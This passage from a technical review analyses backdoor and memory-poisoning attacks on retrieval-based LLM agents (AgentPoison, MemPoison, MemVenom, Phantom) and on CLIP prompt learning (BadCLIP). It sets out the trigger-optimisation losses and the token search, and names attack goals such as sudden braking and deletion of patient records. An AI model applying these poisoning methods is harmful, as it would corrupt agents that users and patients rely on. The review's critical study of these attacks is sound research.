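Each record in an agent's memory pairs a past query, the key, with what the agent did in response, the value. The retriever compares each new query with the keys and gives the language model the best-matching records as worked examples. In a poisoned record, the key is an ordinary query with the trigger added, and the value leads the agent towards the action the attacker wants. Because the poisoned keys contain the trigger, their embeddings change whenever the search changes the trigger.

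For the driving agent in their tests, Chen and colleagues used genuine past cases where stopping was the right decision, so they didn't need false records. They added the trigger to each case so that the agent would associate it with stopping.

The attacker must be able to add records and read the encoder's weights, though Chen and colleagues report that triggers often work on other encoders too. Unlike some other attacks on retrieval, this one doesn't involve fine-tuning the retriever or the language model. The trigger must also appear in a query. A user is unlikely to type an optimised string by chance, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemPoison* that it could come from a web page or shared document that the agent reads on the user's behalf.

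### An example with angles

Suppose every embedding is a point on a circle, described by a single angle. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The memory holds three benign records, at 0°, 30° and 60°, and the retriever returns only the nearest record.

Trigger A adds 20° to every query. The attacker builds a poisoned record from a query at 30° plus the trigger, so the record is at 50°. Trigger B moves every query to within 5° of 180°, and its poisoned record is at 180°.

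| New query | Trigger A, poisoned record at 50° | Trigger B, poisoned record at 180° |
|---|---|---|
| 10°, with the trigger | Moves to 30° and retrieves the benign record there (1.00 against 0.94) | Moves to between 175° and 185° and retrieves the poisoned record (at least 0.99) |
| 50°, without the trigger | Retrieves the poisoned record (1.00 against 0.98) | Retrieves the benign record at 60° (0.98 against −0.64) |

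Trigger A works on the query the attacker built the record from, but it fails on new queries because they start at different points in the embedding space and the trigger moves them to different places. Its record also sits among the benign ones, so an innocent query can retrieve it. Trigger B works on queries the attacker has never seen because it moves them to nearly the same place wherever they started.

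AgentPoison searches for a trigger that makes the average angle between a triggered query and a benign record large, and the average angle between a triggered query and the centre of the triggered group small. Suppose three training queries lie at 0°, 30° and 60°, and trigger B moves them to 175°, 180° and 185°. The average angle to a benign record is 33° under trigger A and 149° under B. The average angle to the centre of the triggered group is 20° under A and about 3° under B.

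Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and no empty half, but the picture is still fairly accurate. For *MemPoison*, which uses the same clustering idea, Wang and colleagues added a learned trigger to each of 2,000 ordinary records. Similarities between triggered texts were high and fell within a narrow range. Similarities between ordinary texts varied much more, and those between a triggered text and an ordinary one tended to be the lowest.

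### The four losses

Let $E$ be the encoder, $t$ the trigger, and $Q$ a set of ordinary queries that the attacker uses for the search. The attacker groups the embeddings of the benign keys into $N$ clusters with centres $c_1,\dots,c_N$. The uniqueness loss is the average distance from triggered queries to these centres, with a minus sign so that a lower loss means a greater distance:

$$L_{\mathrm{uni}}(t)=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\big\|E(q\oplus t)-c_n\big\|.$$

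The compactness loss is the average distance from triggered queries to their own mean, $\bar E(t)$:

$$L_{\mathrm{cpt}}(t)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big\|E(q\oplus t)-\bar E(t)\big\|.$$

Retrieving the poisoned records is only half of the attack, since the language model must also act on them. Let $a^*$ be the action the attacker wants, $\mathcal D'$ the memory with the poisoned records in it, and $R$ the retrieval step. The target loss is low when the model gives that action a high probability:

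$$L_{\mathrm{tar}}(t)=-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p\big(a^*\mid q\oplus t,\;R(q\oplus t,\mathcal D')\big).$$

Finally, the coherence loss measures how odd the triggered query looks to a small language model, GPT-2 in the experiments. If the triggered query consists of the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{coh}}(t)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_{\mathrm{GPT\text{-}2}}(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

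Fluent text has a low coherence loss, which matters if a filter checks queries for gibberish. The full problem treats the two geometric losses as the goal and the other two as limits:

$$\min_t\;L_{\mathrm{uni}}(t)+\lambda L_{\mathrm{cpt}}(t)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\mathrm{tar}}(t)\le\eta_{\mathrm{tar}},\quad L_{\mathrm{coh}}(t)\le\eta_{\mathrm{coh}}.$$

Chen and colleagues list the limit on the target loss as 0.8, which can't be quite right. The loss is minus a probability, so it is never above zero, and every trigger would satisfy that limit. They presumably meant an average probability of at least 0.8.

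The two geometric losses push triggered queries close to one another and far from everything else. Neither loss includes a term for the poisoned records, but the key of each poisoned record is itself a triggered query, so it ends up in the same place. The trigger should work on new queries because the search for a trigger favors those that make the rest of the query matter less.

### Searching through tokens

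An attacker can change a pixel slightly and see whether the loss falls, but can't change a token slightly, because tokens are discrete. AgentPoison therefore uses gradients to choose candidate replacement tokens and then tests them. This technique goes back to HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers.

The search starts from a short phrase that a language model wrote to suit the agent's task. In each round, it picks one token of the trigger at random and uses the gradient of the geometric losses to estimate roughly how much each possible replacement in the vocabulary would change the loss. It keeps the few hundred most promising replacements and samples from them, favouring those that make the text coherent. It then discards candidates that make the target action less likely, unless they already meet the limit, and swaps in the one that most improves the objective.

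The limit on the target action is loose because hardly any candidate meets it in the early rounds, so a strict limit would leave the search with no candidates to continue from. Chen and colleagues describe the method as a beam search, which develops several triggers in parallel, but their settings give a beam size of one, so it improved a single trigger step by step.

### Three agents and four other attacks

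Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on three agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements using 23,000 stored driving experiences, and the attacker wanted it to stop the car suddenly. A ReAct question-answering agent used 10,000 Wikipedia passages to answer questions from StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps of reasoning, and the attacker wanted it to give a wrong or unhelpful answer. EHRAgent writes code to look things up in electronic health records, and the attacker wanted it to delete patient data.

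Each agent ran on GPT-3.5 and on a version of LLaMA 3. Each also ran with two kinds of retriever, one trained to tell matching texts from non-matching ones and one trained together with a language model, for a total of twelve settings. The test queries did not overlap with the examples behind the poisoned records, so the attack had to work on new queries for the same task.

The paper reports three success rates. Retrieval success is the share of triggered queries for which every retrieved record is poisoned. Action success is the share of those queries where the agent outputs the target action. End-to-end success is the share of all triggered queries that end in the harmful outcome, such as a planned path that strays too far from the correct one.

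The four comparison attacks were developed for other purposes. GCG and AutoDAN search for text that makes a chat model ignore its safety training. CPA, the corpus poisoning attack, optimises passages so that a retriever returns them for many queries. BadChain puts a trigger phrase into worked examples of reasoning. The table gives averages over the twelve settings, calculated from the published results.

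| Attack | Retrieval success | End-to-end success | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 81% | 63% | 0.0 |
| CPA | 58% | 49% | −6.0 |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 44% | −5.1 |
| BadChain | 27% | 42% | −3.9 |
| GCG | 20% | 39% | −2.7 |

AgentPoison clearly does best on retrieval, without making the agents noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. CPA also targets retrieval, but its poisoned passages are retrieved for ordinary queries too, much as the record for trigger A was.

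Chen and colleagues report that AgentPoison averages 81.2% retrieval success, 62.6% end-to-end success and a 0.74-point loss of clean accuracy. They calculated the last figure by counting every rise in accuracy as no change. With the rises included, the average loss is about 0.03 points. The test sets held only 100 to 250 queries, so the rises, of up to 3.3 points, and some of the falls are probably due to chance.

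### What the headline figures measure

The abstract of Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) reports an average attack success rate of at least 80% on each agent ("over 80%" in the first version, posted in July 2024). This figure can only refer to retrieval, because end-to-end success was 57.5% for Agent-Driver, 68.5% for StrategyQA and 61.6% for EHRAgent. Even for retrieval, the claim doesn't hold on StrategyQA, where success averaged 63.8%, compared with 81.2% on Agent-Driver and 98.4% on EHRAgent. The introduction is clearer because it gives separate figures of 82% for retrieval and 63% for end-to-end success.

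The end-to-end figure includes some harmful outcomes that would have happened anyway. On StrategyQA, a wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, and the agents were often wrong without any attack. With LLaMA 3 and the second type of retriever, the agent retrieved BadChain's poisoned records for 1.2% of queries and never produced the target action, yet BadChain scored 45.1% end to end. The same agent got 49% of its questions wrong when it wasn't under attack. Across the four StrategyQA settings, AgentPoison averaged 68.5% end to end, compared with an ordinary error rate of about 44%.

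Multiplying retrieval success by action success in each setting suggests that, on average, the agents retrieved only poisoned records and then took the target action in about 49% of tests, well below the end-to-end rate of 62.6%. The gap is widest for EHRAgent on LLaMA 3 with the second retriever, where the agent followed this intended route in about 7% of tests but the end-to-end rate was 68.9%. Perhaps the poisoned examples led the agent to delete data without first stating the target action in its reasoning. Without an end-to-end rate for the unattacked agents, it's hard to tell how much the trigger contributed.

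The stated poison rate of under 0.1% is correct for two of the three agents, which had 20 poisoned records among 23,000 (0.09%) and 4 among 10,000 (0.04%). The third, EHRAgent, had 2 among 700 (0.29%). EHRAgent originally came with only four stored experiences, and Chen and colleagues enlarged its memory because nearly every attack worked on a memory that small.

They also claim that the attack works well with one poisoned record and a one-token trigger, but they tested these conditions in separate experiments. Retrieval success averaged 62% with one record and a four-token trigger, and was 79% with 32 records and a one-token trigger. The 62% figure is also hard to reconcile with the definition of retrieval success, which requires every retrieved record to be poisoned. A single poisoned record can meet that definition only if the agent retrieves one record at a time.

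### Which losses matter

Chen and colleagues removed one loss at a time, using GPT-3.5 and the first type of retriever. Each cell shows retrieval success, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Loss removed | Agent-Driver | StrategyQA | EHRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 / 91.1 | 65.5 / 65.7 | 98.9 / 72.9 |
| Uniqueness | 57.4 / 87.8 | 25.5 / 57.1 | 65.6 / 65.6 |
| Compactness | 63.0 / 90.1 | 38.6 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 72.5 |
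| Target | 81.3 / 91.3 | 57.1 / 62.0 | 90.2 / 75.4 |
| Coherence | 83.5 / 91.5 | 67.7 / 67.1 | 95.4 / 77.0 |

The two geometric losses matter most, and uniqueness matters more than compactness. The paper states that clean accuracy is more sensitive to compactness, but its results show the opposite. Removing uniqueness lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 8.6 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.9 points for compactness. The angle example suggests an explanation. If triggered queries land among the benign records, the poisoned records are there too, and ordinary queries start to retrieve them.

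In *MemPoison*, by contrast, removing its version of the compactness loss had the larger effect. The share of triggered queries whose top result was the poisoned record fell from 94–98% to 24–56% across three agents, compared with 33–78% when its version of the uniqueness loss was removed. The two attacks differ in several ways, including how they build the stored text, so it is safer to conclude that both losses matter than to rank them.

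There is surprisingly little evidence that the target loss helps. When it was removed, end-to-end success fell from 58.6% to 45.9% on StrategyQA, changed little on Agent-Driver, and rose from 58.3% to 83.6% on EHRAgent. The coherence loss mainly affects how naturally the trigger reads. Without it, the perplexity of triggered queries (a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model) more than doubled on Agent-Driver and nearly doubled on EHRAgent, while retrieval success barely changed.

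### Tests by other researchers

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted AgentPoison to make question-answering systems refuse to answer. On four of five standard question sets, the attack succeeded for 99% or 100% of triggered questions. On the fifth, BoolQ, it never succeeded, even though the system retrieved the poisoned texts perfectly.

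The researchers then added many more texts with correct answers to the knowledge bases. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 100% to 1% on HotpotQA. The retrieval score on Natural Questions also dropped, from 1.00 to 0.09. If the trigger sent every query to a distant region, as trigger B does, adding texts close to the original question shouldn't matter. The drop suggests that a triggered question keeps much of its original meaning, and that the poisoned texts had been retrieved because few other texts matched the question well.

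AgentPoison also assumes that the memory stores a record exactly as the attacker wrote it. In many newer agents, a language model extracts facts from conversations and rewrites them before storing them. *MemPoison* compared the two arrangements by planting one poisoned record among 2,000 ordinary ones. When the memory stored records unchanged, AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate was 72% on a personal agent, 51% on a medical agent and 43% on a financial agent. With three memory systems that rewrite their entries, the rate ranged from 0% to 31% and was below 7% in seven of the nine combinations of system and agent.

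The rewriting step can drop the trigger as meaningless, reword it, or store it separately from the harmful content. In one case the memory kept both parts in 79% of attempts, but triggered queries never retrieved the poisoned entry as the top result. *MemPoison* keeps the clustering objective and adds a term that favours triggers likely to survive rewriting. It also joins the trigger and the harmful content in a single statement. Its success rate in the same nine cases was 77% to 95%. Wang and colleagues had to adapt AgentPoison to a setting it wasn't built for, and their version was probably not as strong as it could be, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

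### Screenshots in place of text

Web agents often look at pages as images, and some use the current screenshot as the query to their memory. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemVenom*, applied the clustering idea to these agents in June 2026. Their trigger $\tau$ is a small visual pattern at a fixed place on the page. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $C(\tau)$ the average embedding of a set of screenshots with the trigger, and $C_{\mathrm{raw}}$ the average embedding of the same screenshots without it. The search minimises

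$$L_{\mathrm{cmp}}(\tau)-\lambda_1\,d\big(C(\tau),C_{\mathrm{raw}}\big)+\lambda_2L_{\mathrm{space}}(\tau)+\lambda_3L_{\mathrm{reg}}(\tau),$$

where $d$ is a distance between embeddings. The first term is the compactness loss again. The next two split AgentPoison's uniqueness loss in two, pushing triggered screenshots away from ordinary screenshots and from the items already in memory. The last term restrains the trigger's appearance. The attacker then takes the triggered screenshot nearest to the centre of the cluster and stores it as the poisoned item.

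Zhang and colleagues call the attack black-box, meaning that the attacker can't see inside the system, but $\phi$ in this objective is the retrieval system's own encoder. An attacker without access to that encoder would have to use a surrogate model and rely on the trigger transferring to the real one.

The tests covered three web agents, four vision-language models and four harmful goals, 48 combinations in all. On average, the agent retrieved at least one poisoned item in 96% of tests and also carried out the attacker's goal in 72%. The 96% isn't comparable with AgentPoison's 81.2%, which counts only cases where every retrieved record was poisoned. End-to-end success ranged from 22.5% to 99.15%, and the abstract gives the highest figure.

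In a direct comparison over four settings, the agent retrieved the items planted by an adapted AgentPoison in 90% to 98% of tests and those planted by MemVenom in 95% to 99%. The full attack succeeded 68% to 87% of the time with AgentPoison and 80% to 94% with MemVenom. Most of MemVenom's advantage therefore came after retrieval, from a second stage that pushes the agent to follow what it has retrieved. The effect on ordinary tasks is hard to judge because the agents completed only 12% to 47% of them before the attack, and their scores rose about as often as they fell after poisoning.

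### Keeping a natural phrase and optimising the document

In *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), the attacker optimises a document instead of the trigger. The attacker picks a phrase that people already use in their questions, such as the name of a company or a celebrity, and optimises the document so that the retriever returns it only when a question contains the phrase. Phantom is a backdoor in the sense used here, and it changes no model's weights, but it doesn't learn the trigger.

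Let $p$ be the poisoned document, $s$ the chosen phrase, and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ ordinary queries without it. The search changes the words of $p$ to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{ret}}(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(E(p),E(q_j)\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(E(p),E(q_j\oplus s)\big)\Big].$$

The loss is low when the document is close to queries with the phrase and far from the same queries without it. The rest of the document contains an instruction for the language model, sometimes with a second optimised string that makes the model more likely to follow the instruction.

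The main benefit for the attacker is that ordinary users set off the attack by asking about the company, so nobody has to add anything to their queries. The attacker can also choose which company's name to use. A trigger in a query has to be short, but a document can hold the long optimised passage that Phantom needs. In a test with one phrase, the retriever missed the document for 82.3% of queries when the passage had 32 tokens, and for 4% when it had 128. Simply repeating the phrase in the document didn't work at all.

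Chaudhari and colleagues tested six phrases with Contriever, a widely used retriever, on real questions that contained them. The poisoned document was missing from the top five results for 0% to 10.7% of the questions. When the goal was a hostile opinion about the named company or person, the full attack succeeded 80% to 96% of the time across four language models, which never gave such an opinion without the attack. When the goal was a refusal to answer, it succeeded 67% to 100% of the time, but some of these models often refuse even without it. Gemma-7B declined 57.3% of questions about one company without the attack and 66.7% with it.

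An attacker who uses a natural phrase as the trigger has to accept its effect on the embedding. If adding the phrase hardly changes a query's embedding, no document can be close to the queries with the phrase and far from the rest. Chaudhari and colleagues give a geometric condition for a usable phrase, which is roughly that a flat boundary must separate the embeddings of queries with the phrase from those without it. They tried 198 phrases, and only about half were usable by a lenient standard. The distance between the average embeddings of the two groups predicted fairly well which phrases were usable. AgentPoison's uniqueness and compactness losses create this separation, whereas Phantom's attacker has to find a phrase that already produces it.

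When the trigger is a natural phrase, the poisoned document also has to compete with genuine documents on the same subject. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) found that poisoned documents aimed at every query containing a certain product name did relatively badly at retrieval, and suggests that genuine documents about the product crowded them out. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark, Phantom's document was never retrieved on any of the five standard question sets, so the attack failed completely, while AgentPoison succeeded on four. A poorly chosen phrase or a different retriever could explain that failure. In Chaudhari and colleagues' own tests, an older retriever called DPR missed the document for 29% to 62% of questions, depending on the phrase.

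## What does testing on classes absent from training show?

AgentPoison was tested on new queries from the same tasks as the queries used to learn its trigger. AnyDoor was tested on pictures from the same collections as the pictures used in its search. Results like these show that an attack works on examples the attacker didn't use, but they don't show whether it works on categories missing from the attacker's examples.

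Suppose an attacker learns a trigger from photographs of dogs, horses and lorries to make the model label every marked picture "cat", and the trigger works on 99% of new photographs of those classes. It may work on any picture, or it may only hide what is typical of those three classes, or only make "cat" a better match than those three labels. The trigger would work on new photographs of dogs in all three cases, so telling them apart requires photographs of something else, such as teapots, with "teapot" among the labels the model may choose.

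Researchers in zero-shot learning, who build systems to recognise classes without any training images of them, were dividing datasets by class before CLIP existed. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, used the same kind of split to find a flaw in CoOp's fixed prompts. CoOp correctly labelled 82.69% of pictures from classes in its training data and 63.22% of pictures from other classes in the same datasets. CLIP with hand-written captions scored 74.22% on those other classes, so training the prompts had lowered accuracy on them. CoCoOp, which uses image-specific prompts, scored 71.69%. Papers on prompt learning still report results this way, including *Plug-and-play Class-aware Knowledge Injection for Prompt Learning with Visual-Language Model* (2026).

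### The protocol on a dataset with 100 classes

Bai and colleagues applied this class-disjoint split to BadCLIP. On a dataset with 100 classes, it works as follows:

1. The tester divides the classes into two groups of 50, with no class in both. One group is "seen" and the other "unseen".
2. The attacker picks a target class from the seen group and trains on 16 labelled images of each seen class, 800 in all.
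3. The tester measures clean accuracy and ASR on new images of the seen classes, with the 50 seen names as the possible labels.
4. The tester then does the same with images of the unseen classes. For clean accuracy, the possible labels are the 50 unseen names. For the ASR, the tester adds the name of the target class, which makes 51.

Without the extra name in step 4, the ASR would always be zero, because the model can only choose a label on its list. A model guessing at random among 51 labels would pick the target about 2% of the time.

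Unlike the seen test, the unseen test therefore uses pictures of new kinds of object, and the target's caption has to rank above 50 captions that were not used in training.

### BadCLIP on seen and unseen classes

BadCLIP's average attack success rate (ASR) over 11 datasets was 99.52% on seen classes and 99.02% on unseen ones. The table shows the average and the results for five of the datasets, with clean accuracy on the unseen classes for comparison. All figures are percentages.

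| Dataset | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen | Clean accuracy, unseen | Same, CoCoOp without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general objects) | 99.90 | 99.40 | 70.33 | 70.43 |
| OxfordPets (breeds) | 98.70 | 99.23 | 84.03 | 97.69 |
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft models) | 99.93 | 99.43 | 31.83 | 23.71 |
| DTD (textures) | 98.93 | 96.93 | 49.77 | 56.00 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 99.27 | 97.73 | 53.40 | 60.04 |
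| Average of all 11 | 99.52 | 99.02 | 69.86 | 71.69 |

ASR fell by at most two percentage points, on DTD, and was slightly higher for unseen breeds than for seen ones on OxfordPets. The aircraft results show that the attack doesn't depend on the model recognising what is in the picture. The model classified fewer than a third of the unseen aircraft correctly, but with the trigger added, it classified nearly all of them as the target.

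The drop in accuracy for ordinary users is easier to see on unseen classes. On seen classes the compromised system was about ten points more accurate than CLIP with hand-written captions, but on unseen classes it was about four points less accurate (69.86% against 74.22%). Most of that loss comes from prompt learning, since CoCoOp without a backdoor is also less accurate than CLIP. The comparison also slightly favors CLIP because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, its developers had tuned the hand-written captions with all the test classes in view. The exception is OxfordPets, where the attack lowered clean accuracy by nearly 14 points relative to CoCoOp, and a customer who tried the system on new breeds might well notice.

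### The same attack with fixed prompts

Bai and colleagues ran the same two tests on a version of BadCLIP that differs only in using fixed prompts, so the trigger can't change the captions.

| Prompts | Clean accuracy, seen | ASR, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen | ASR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 76.19 | 95.31 | 62.73 | 2.21 |
| Image-specific (BadCLIP) | 79.55 | 99.52 | 69.86 | 99.02 |

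Both versions work well on seen classes, one slightly better than the other. On unseen classes the fixed version hardly works, and its 2.21% is about what random guessing among 51 labels would produce. Testing only new pictures of the training classes would not have revealed this failure.

With fixed prompts, the target's caption is identical in both tests, because the learned vectors and the class name stay the same. The failure must therefore come from the new pictures, the new competing captions, or both. Perhaps the trigger moved the new pictures less far towards the target. Or perhaps training had moved the other 49 seen captions away from the triggered pictures, while some of the 50 unseen captions were still closer to those pictures than the target's caption was. Testing unseen pictures against the seen captions would separate the two explanations, but Bai and colleagues report no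 such test.

Image-specific prompts constrain the attacker less than a fixed prompt does. A fixed prompt uses the same vectors for clean and triggered pictures, so the need for clean accuracy limits how far it can favour the target. BadCLIP's context generator can produce ordinary vectors for a clean picture and very different ones for a triggered picture. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) observed this in *CLIP-Inspector*, a study of how to detect backdoors in CLIP systems with trained prompts. On pictures unrelated to the training data, the image embeddings with and without the trigger largely overlapped, but the generator's vectors for the triggered pictures formed a tight cluster. When the trigger is present, the generator's output thus depends mostly on the trigger and little on the subject of the picture, much as AgentPoison's trigger makes the rest of a query matter less. This would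 explain why a new class makes so little difference.

The results suggest that BadCLIP generalises mainly because of its trained generator, which the learned trigger activates. This conclusion is narrower than Zhou and colleagues' explanation for CoCoOp's clean accuracy, that image-specific prompts generalise better. Their explanation is now in some doubt, because *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the image information that CoCoOp's generator receives with fixed random noise, and accuracy rose on both the training classes and new ones. The attack in its present form would fail with the same change, because the trigger could no longer affect the captions.

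### What the harmonic mean reveals

To combine the seen and unseen results in one figure, Bai and colleagues use the harmonic mean. For two rates $a$ and $b$, it is

$$H(a,b)=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, chose the harmonic mean over the ordinary average because a very high score on seen classes can raise the ordinary average even when the score on unseen classes is poor. The fixed-prompt attack is an extreme case, with success rates of 95.31% on seen classes and 2.21% on unseen classes. The ordinary average is 48.76%, which suggests an attack that works about half the time. The harmonic mean is only 4.32%, because it can never be more than twice the smaller rate.

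Bai and colleagues, however, report 3.81%. The difference comes from the order of the calculation. They work out a harmonic mean for each of the 11 datasets and then average those, whereas 4.32% comes from averaging the rates first. If $s_d$ and $u_d$ are the seen and unseen rates on dataset $d$, out of $D$ datasets, and $\bar s$ and $\bar u$ are their averages, then

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}H(s_d,u_d)\;\le\;H(\bar s,\bar u).$$

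Suppose an attack has a seen ASR of 90% on each of two datasets, and an unseen ASR of 20% on one and 0% on the other. The harmonic means of seen and unseen ASR are 32.7% and 0%, which average 16.4%. Averaging the rates first gives 90% and 10%, and their harmonic mean is 18%. The first method gives a lower figure because each extra point of unseen ASR adds less to the harmonic mean than the point before it, so going from 10% to 20% on one dataset raises the harmonic mean by less than going from 10% to 0% on the other lowers it.

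The same difference appears in the clean accuracies. For CLIP with hand-written captions, Zhou and colleagues average first and report 71.70%, while Bai and colleagues report 71.59% from the same per-dataset results. That gap is only 0.11 points, but the gap for the fixed-prompt attack is about half a point out of four, which implies that its unseen ASR varied widely between datasets. The attack probably had some success on one or two datasets and almost none on the rest. For example, an unseen ASR of about 20% on one dataset and about 0.4% on the other ten would give an average unseen ASR of 2.21% and an average harmonic mean of 3.8%.

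BadCLIP's harmonic mean ASR is 99.26%, and the attack comes close to that with little training data. With one image per class, its harmonic mean ASR was 88.25% on Caltech101 (general objects), 94.77% on UCF101 (human actions) and 98.01% on StanfordCars. With four images per class, it was above 98% on all three.

### New datasets and new styles of picture

The two halves of a split dataset share a source and often a subject, such as flowers or food, so Bai and colleagues also trained BadCLIP on ImageNet and tested it on the other ten datasets without further training. The target was still an ImageNet class, so the attack had to make the model assign that class to pictures of textures, cars or meals.

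The average ASR was 99.98%. It was 100% on nine datasets and 99.77% on the tenth, DTD. Clean accuracy averaged 65.31%, almost the same as that of CLIP with hand-written captions (65.02%) and CoCoOp (65.74%).

Oddly, the attack did better on entirely different datasets than on the unseen halves of the datasets it had trained on. A likely reason is that training on 16 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes provides 16,000 very varied images, while training on half the classes of a 100-class dataset provides only 800. Nobody has tested this explanation by training on a smaller part of ImageNet. ImageNet also contains some of the breeds in OxfordPets, so not all the classes in that dataset were unseen. Food101 and UCF101, on which the ASR was also 100%, have quite different categories and are better evidence that the attack works on unseen classes.

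Another test used four variants of ImageNet, including one of sketches. The ASR averaged 99.92% and was lowest on the sketches, at 99.70%. These variants reuse ImageNet's classes, so the test covers changes in how pictures look but gives little evidence about new kinds of object.

### Other attacks on the same split

In April 2026 Jindal and colleagues reused the split on ten of the 11 datasets, leaving out StanfordCars. They state that they added the target class to the unseen labels when measuring the ASR. They repeated BadCLIP and adapted three older attacks to CoCoOp, poisoning 10% of the training images in each case. Blended lays a fixed pattern of random noise over the picture, WaNet bends the picture slightly, and SIBA makes faint changes to about 3% of the pixels. The last row of the table is a variant of BadCLIP that Jindal and colleagues trained to respond to the exact trigger and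 ignore near copies.

| Attack | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 99.04 | 96.70 | 2.3 |
| Blended | 99.73 | 97.65 | 2.1 |
| WaNet | 92.52 | 81.64 | 10.9 |
| SIBA | 66.30 | 52.18 | 14.1 |
| BadCLIP, exact trigger only | 64.07 | 48.02 | 16.1 |

BadCLIP's result held up fairly well. The ASR fell more on unseen classes than the half-point Bai and colleagues had found, but it was still above 90% on every dataset. Clean accuracy on unseen OxfordPets breeds fell by about four points, a smaller loss than before.

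Some attacks did much worse on unseen classes than the averages suggest. On EuroSAT, WaNet's ASR fell from 86.79% on seen classes to 44.36% on unseen ones. On FGVCAircraft, SIBA's ASR fell from 57.86% to 13.38%, and the exact-trigger version of BadCLIP fell from 93.04% to 35.03%. All five attacks used image-specific prompts, so these prompts alone don't guarantee that a backdoor carries over to new classes. Jindal and colleagues attribute SIBA's low ASR to the small number of pixels it is allowed to change, which gives the generator only a weak signal. A weak signal might also be harder to pick up in unfamiliar images, though this is a guess.

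The Blended result matters most for trigger learning because its pattern is random noise that nobody optimised, yet it carried over to unseen classes about as well as BadCLIP's learned trigger. A system can therefore respond to a trigger on unseen classes even if the trigger wasn't learned, as long as the system was trained to respond to it. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Blended changes pixels by at least 40 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, while BadCLIP's limit is 4. Learning the trigger may be what allows BadCLIP's changes to be so faint.

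Jindal and colleagues also tested learned triggers on systems with no backdoor. Their detector searches for triggers while the delivered system stays frozen, using 1,000 photographs unrelated to the candidate classes and the same limit on pixel changes as BadCLIP. On a clean system trained on Caltech101, the trigger it found for the class used as the target elsewhere had an ASR of only 7.5%, and the best trigger for any other candidate class reached about 34%. On the system with BadCLIP's backdoor, the same search found a trigger for the target class with an ASR of 94.7%. Each search lasted a single pass through the photographs, about 32 steps, so a longer search could probably find a stronger trigger on the clean system. Even so, the gap supports the view that most of BadCLIP's success depends on the trained generator.

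### What the unseen classes share with training

In all of these tests, the pictures come from new classes, but the target class is one the attacker trained on. This does not limit most attackers, who know in advance which label they want. However, a 99% ASR on unseen classes does not show whether the attack can redirect pictures to a new target without further training. Bai and colleagues also used only one target for each of the 11 datasets, the first class on the list.

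Some attacks depend heavily on the target's exact wording. TrAP, the attack on object detectors, almost stopped working when Raj and Arora put an article before the target's name. Other changes did less damage. Replacing "bus" with its plural left the ASR at 0.71, and "omnibus" left it at 0.49. These changes weakened the attack, but the detector still found objects in clean pictures nearly as well as before. BadCLIP might have the same weakness, but Bai and colleagues report no test with a reworded target.

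The test also gives the seen and unseen halves separate lists of labels, which makes the task easier than it would be for a user who needs all the classes at once. CLIP with hand-written captions scored 72.43% on the seen half of ImageNet and 68.14% on the unseen half, but 66.74% when it had to choose among all 1,000 classes. Xian and colleagues argue that using the full list is more realistic, and they adopted the harmonic mean for that test. The full list would probably affect BadCLIP's ASR less than its clean accuracy, because the target's caption already scores higher than the other seen captions on seen pictures and the unseen captions on unseen pictures, though nobody has checked it against both at once.

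A more basic problem is that CLIP was probably trained on these classes, even though the attacker's training data excludes them. Xian and colleagues found the same problem in earlier research on image recognition. In a standard dataset of animals, six of the ten supposedly unseen test classes were among the ImageNet classes used to pre-train the image network, and every method they tried was more accurate on the overlapping classes. They therefore designed new splits that kept such classes out of the test set.

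That remedy isn't available for CLIP, because OpenAI has not released its 400 million training pairs. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) consider it almost certain that CLIP was trained on most of the classes in the usual test datasets. They tried to remove its knowledge of those classes by weakening the weights that mattered most for them, while leaving its other abilities nearly intact. They then gave 13 prompt-learning and similar methods a few labelled examples of those classes. CoOp's average accuracy was 15.3%, compared with 71.4% on the original CLIP, and CoCoOp's was 6.8%. Models trained from scratch without certain classes showed a similar pattern, so the drop is less likely to have been a side effect of changing the weights.

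Kravets and colleagues measured clean accuracy, so we can't assume their result applies to ASRs. A model must have learned a picture's class to label it correctly, but it only needs to respond to the trigger to send the picture to the target, as the results on barely recognised aircraft show. Pictures of subjects absent from CLIP's training might even be easier to redirect, because no other caption would match them well. But the generator learned to respond to the trigger using features from an image encoder that had already learned all these subjects, and it might behave differently with features unlike those it was trained on. Running BadCLIP on a CLIP model after unlearning would answer the question.

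### When the target is also unknown

Person re-identification systems match photographs of the same person from different cameras. Given a query photograph, the system ranks a gallery of stored photographs by their similarity to the query. Each person is a class, and no one in the test data appears in the training data, so an attacker who wants the system to mistake one person for another can't train on the target.

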